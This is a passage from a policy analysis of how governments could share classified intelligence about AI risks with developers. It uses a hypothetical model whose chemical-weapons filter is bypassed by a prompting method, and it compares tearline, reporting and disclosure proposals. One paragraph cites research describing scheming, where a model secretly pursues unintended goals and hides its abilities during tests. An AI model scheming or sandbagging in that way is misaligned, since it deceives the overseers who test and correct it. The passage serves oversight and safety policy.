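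Declassifying on a fixed date suits a report that is secret because of its source, since an informant may be safe after some years. It works poorly for the prompting method in Annex B of the Model M report, because the developer might need a week or a year to repair the model. Officials could instead declassify the method once the model is repaired.

The government would supply intelligence to help companies design classifiers and decide how strict their safeguards should be. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, and new findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The centre would also test models on its classified computers. A cleared engineer from Model M's developer could presumably test a new filter there against the wording in Annex B, but take home only the score, and only if an official approved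 its release.

Companies may fear that the government will use their reports against them. Hersman wants "clear firewalls" to prevent regulators and law enforcement from using shared data in punitive action, and legal protection for companies that share in good faith. Read literally, the firewall would also stop police from using a shared prompt against the person who typed it. She probably means to protect only the companies, since she also wants agencies to respond quickly to misuse, but the centre's rules would have to make this clear.

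Hersman would start with biology. Companies and the government already have unclassified channels for sharing information about hacking, but nothing comparable for biological threats, where real cases are rare and much of the useful intelligence is highly classified. She cites a benchmark on which leading models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists by 2025, though she acknowledges that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

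### Using offices that already exist

Hersman leaves open which part of the government would house the centre. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose giving the job to ODNI, working with CAISI. ODNI would collect classified intelligence, while CAISI would gather companies' risk reports and outside evaluators' results. ODNI would then send findings at suitable classification levels to industry and to the chief AI officers of federal agencies. Rosen and Covino would model these channels on the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative, which serves the companies that run essential services.

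This would probably be quicker than creating a new centre, but CAISI is small. It received only $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They recommend $59.2 million a year, and Rosen and Covino recommend at least $84 million.

Egan and her co-authors focus more on what the government can learn from developers. They want legal protection for whistleblowers, and a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. These measures might help an agency discover Model M's weakness sooner, but they would not help the developer learn what the agency knew. However, the report also recommends including AI companies in a planned information sharing and analysis centre for AI, through which the government and developers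 could warn each other.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues more directly for sending intelligence to companies, because it would help developers assess risks and protect their models from theft. If sharing a report would expose a source, agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. This general security advice would help a company guard its data centre, but Model M's engineers would not learn from it which questions get past the filter.

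CSET suggests that CAISI, or the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, could receive sensitive findings and decide who else should have them. It also wants more outside researchers to test models, with protection from lawsuits and account suspensions. That protection could let the academic chemist who kept asking a chatbot about nerve agents continue her work, but she still would not see any intelligence.

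Companies already have one sharing channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving filters or designing tests.

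The forum reports "concrete" improvements in the first year but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved. The forum is still exploring how to share with governments. If Model M's developer belonged to the forum and received an unclassified tearline, it could use the agreement to warn the other five companies, provided the agency allowed it.

### Earlier designs

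Several of these ideas go back to 2024. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw often reports it privately so the vendor can fix it before anyone publishes the details. Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities would apply the same practice to AI abilities that have both harmful and beneficial uses. A developer or independent researcher would send evidence to a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies and companies able to respond.

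*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share different information with different groups. Developers would tell only the government about their training data, training methods and planned uses. They would share evidence about risks and safeguards with the government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. In biology, for example, these experts could see whether a model had helped someone synthesise a dangerous pathogen, but not the list of biology papers in its training data.

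The experts would need strong information security, knowledge of a risky field and skill at spotting how systems can fail. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, since a training method can also be a safeguard. Their plan is the most generous to academics, but it covers companies' information, so an expert who qualified under it would still need a clearance or a tearline to learn anything from an intelligence report.

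Pistillo and Stix designed their zones to detect simpler abilities before a dangerous one appears. They compare this to noticing that a thief has learned to pick locks before the thief robs a vault. One of their examples is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. An early sign would be that the model can reason about itself, and a much later one would be that it can hide its abilities during tests.

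Under the plan, developers would report early signs of danger to a government AI institute before releasing a model. Institutes in different countries could then warn one another, using tearlines where the full report was too sensitive to share. Early signs are less dangerous to describe, so officials could share more when developers have the most time to act.

Ortega (2025) proposes compulsory reporting in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. If anything later weakened a claim in the case, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

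This power could help developers who never see the secret report. If two other models shared Model M's weakness, the agency could order their developers to install a particular kind of filter without describing the informant or the chemical step. Ortega acknowledges that developers would want to make as few claims as possible, because each one could give them something to report. Ortega suggests having the agency review the documents before release to make sure they cover the main dangers.

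| Proposal | Who would receive findings | Role for academic researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hersman | The centre's cleared staff, government agencies and AI companies | Not named as recipients |
| Rosen and Covino | Federal chief AI officers and industry | Possible members of an expert reserve |
| CSET | AI companies and agencies, with much of the companies' own information going to the public | Wider access to models, not to intelligence |
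| Egan and colleagues | Mainly the government | Helping to test AI systems |
| Frontier Model Forum | The six companies that signed | Not part of the agreement |
| Coordinated disclosure | A government coordinator, then agencies and companies that can respond | Reporting what they find |
| Kolt and colleagues | The government, developers that also contribute, and independent experts | Recipients, if they meet the conditions |
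| Pistillo and Stix | Government AI institutes | Not named as recipients |
| Ortega | A government agency, which sends required changes to developers | No assigned task |

### What Memorandum 11 ordered

On 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence", testing AI systems together, helping to vet staff and making data centres more secure.

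Agencies could satisfy this order without sharing any intelligence. The partnerships are also meant to protect American AI technology, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes an effort to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation. A warning that Chinese hackers were trying to steal Model M would clearly fit that purpose, but a warning about the model's chemical advice might not. Hersman saw the same gap and hoped that agencies would use the task to set up her centre anyway.

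The deadline was 3 October. It is unclear whether the agencies had set up a channel for threat intelligence by then, and they did not have to announce the partnerships. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so outsiders may not know everything the agencies had to do. The NSA, the FBI and CISA published their warning about Chinese distillation in September, but they could have done that without a new partnership.

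The partnerships do not explicitly include universities, but university researchers might qualify for a reserve of AI experts from outside government that the memorandum also calls for. The government's personnel office had 120 days to begin creating this reserve, whose members could help with national security problems. Rosen and Covino propose a similar "National AI Reserve Corps" of experts who already have clearances. A chemistry professor in such a corps could read the Model M report in an emergency, but she could not discuss it with her students.

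The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws is a narrower channel. AI companies and infrastructure operators join it voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. It would be a natural place to report a flaw that a model found in a bank's software, but it has no evident role in a chemical or biological finding.

### Too few people with clearances

The shortage of people with security clearances is a problem for all the plans for sharing classified reports, especially because many of the engineers who would repair a model are foreign nationals. One-time briefings would not solve this, because an engineer may need to consult the report many times while trying different repairs.

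Egan and colleagues suggest using federally funded research and development centres for specialised AI work. These independent organisations, some of them run by the nonprofit MITRE, do long-term research for the government and have special access to its data and staff. The United States had 44 of them in November 2025. A centre could employ chemists with security clearances to repeat the Model M test, or to choose a harmless substitute task for a university to study.

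A small cleared group should be enough for many repairs. Two engineers who had read Annex B could write a filter and ask a hundred uncleared colleagues to test it on ordinary traffic. A small cleared group would work much less well for research, because a few reviewers may miss a mistake that a whole field would notice.

### Antitrust and export law

A company that sends a controlled finding to the wrong person could face civil penalties or prosecution, so its lawyers may well advise it to say nothing. Egan and colleagues cite a report that lawyers advised one leading developer not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Companies also have to consider antitrust law, since competitors that pool information can appear to be colluding.

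The antitrust problem looks manageable. Hersman cites a 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as evidence that companies can lawfully share information if they design the arrangement well. Her centre could also combine anonymised reports so that companies would not have to exchange them directly. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information under an agreement written with antitrust law in mind. They would take a bigger risk if they responded to a warning by agreeing on when to release their next models. Each company should make that decision separately unless the government orders a delay.

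Export law is harder to deal with. A formal centre could decide who was eligible to receive a finding and record who did, but it could not waive the law. Hersman accepts that Congress may have to act, and suggests protection like that in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. To be useful, the protection would have to be more dependable than that act, which Congress has repeatedly let lapse.

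### Little reward for releasing

An intelligence officer who releases a tearline that exposes an informant may end an operation and face an investigation. If the officer withholds the tearline, the developer may never learn that it existed. Agencies therefore have a stronger reason to avoid a bad release than to make a useful one.

Under proposals for two-way sharing, agencies would get something in return for their findings. If an agency described how a terrorist had phrased requests to an AI model, the developer could search its records and report how often other customers had done the same. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar incentive for companies, which would receive other developers' safety information only if they contributed their own. But a university has no customer records to offer, and a young company may have few, so a system based on trading information could exclude both.

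Companies also need to trust the agency that receives their reports. According to the forum, companies will share less if taking part could trigger a duty to report to regulators. Pistillo and Stix prefer AI institutes as recipients partly because most of them have no regulatory powers. Ortega's agency would both receive reports and impose changes, which would make it better at getting problems fixed but worse at encouraging developers to share doubts voluntarily. Separate offices could handle the two jobs, but companies would have to believe they were separate.

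### Favouring a company or hurting one

Early knowledge of a flaw is commercially valuable. A cloud company that learns of one first can protect its customers and advertise that it has done so while its rivals are still exposed. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that Executive Order 14409 gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models.

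Officials could also release embarrassing findings about a company they disliked and stay quiet about one they favoured. This is a realistic concern after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Memorandum 11 tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A company whose sharing arrangement was part of a contract could then depend on an official's goodwill to keep receiving warnings. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not mention telling Congress.

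Hersman proposes that companies and the government run the centre jointly. This might stop officials from favouring some companies, though established companies could use their seats to keep out competitors. Kolt and colleagues would remove developers' names from some reports to protect their reputations, but concede that readers may still guess who they are. CSET prefers to make more information public and warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad, but accepts that the government may want to be vague about the most advanced capabilities for a while.

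None of these replies fully prevents favouritism. A useful addition would be a written rule that every developer known to have the same weakness gets the warning at the same time. The agency could keep a list of who received each warning and when, and an inspector general could check it.

### Analysis: changing Directive 209

Hersman calls for tearline procedures, and Directive 209 already contains many of them. The DNI signed the directive and could probably amend it without waiting for Congress. The changes in the table respond to problems in the Model M example, and are analysis rather than part of any of the proposals.

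| Part of the directive | Present rule | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Other intelligence agencies | Let CAISI ask on behalf of developers, evaluators and universities |
| Deadlines | Seven days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat; none for appeals | Add a 72-hour deadline when a model release is near, and 14 days for each appeal |
| Permitted omissions | Eight exclusions, none specifically for dangerous technical content | Add one for details that would materially help an attacker |
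| Reasons for refusal | The agency must explain its refusal | Require it to say whether the source or the content is the problem |
| Appeals | The agency's head, then the DNI | Add a panel outside the intelligence agencies |

A developer cannot request a report it does not know exists, so CAISI should be able to ask intelligence agencies about a subject, such as any recent finding that a commercial model helped with chemical weapons. Developers should not send such questions to the agencies directly, because someone could learn what an agency knew by asking many narrow questions and comparing the answers. CAISI would need enough cleared staff to filter the requests, which is another reason to increase its budget. The Commerce Department would also have to adopt a similar rule for CAISI's own findings, which Directive 209 does not cover.

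The present test for an urgent request is too narrow for AI. Model M's developer might be planning to release a more capable successor on Friday, but an agency could take seven days to answer because no attack is imminent. Ortega would give developers 24 hours to report to an agency. A 72-hour deadline for agencies to answer urgent requests is a compromise that leaves some time to consult the originators, and it could also apply when customer records are about to expire. Agencies should also have to correct a tearline when a technical finding changes, even if their view of the source has not changed.

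The exclusion for dangerous content would need limits, or agencies might use it to remove almost everything from an AI report. To withhold a detail, an agency should have to show that it would help an attacker more than information that is already easy to find. The agency should also have to offer the detail to someone who can repair the model, through a cleared employee if necessary. When the developer reports that the repair is finished, the agency should review the omission.

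Some details may be too sensitive to publish but not secret enough to classify. Pistillo and Stix point out that American officials can mark such material "Controlled Unclassified Information", which limits how people handle and share it. An agency could use this marking for the tearline that named Model M, so that uncleared engineers could read it. If the developer had no contract with the government, it would probably have to sign an agreement before the limits applied to it.

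Knowing the reason for a refusal would help CAISI improve its request. If the content was too dangerous, CAISI could ask for a version for fewer readers. If the refusal was meant to protect a source, CAISI could suggest vaguer wording or wait until the informant was safe. But telling a developer that the agency was protecting a source would reveal that the agency had one. The agency should give its full reasons to a cleared official at CAISI, who could tell the developer only whether to expect a tearline.

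Every appeal now ends with the DNI, whose job includes protecting intelligence sources. A panel could include cleared chemists, biologists and computer scientists, perhaps from the new expert reserve, and officials from CAISI and the Energy Department. Its advice on sources should not bind the DNI, who is accountable for any harm to them. The scientists would usually know more than the DNI about whether a chemical detail is too dangerous to release, so their decision on that should stand unless the president overrules it. The panel could not release Restricted Data or set aside export controls, and a university would still have to persuade CAISI to bring its case.
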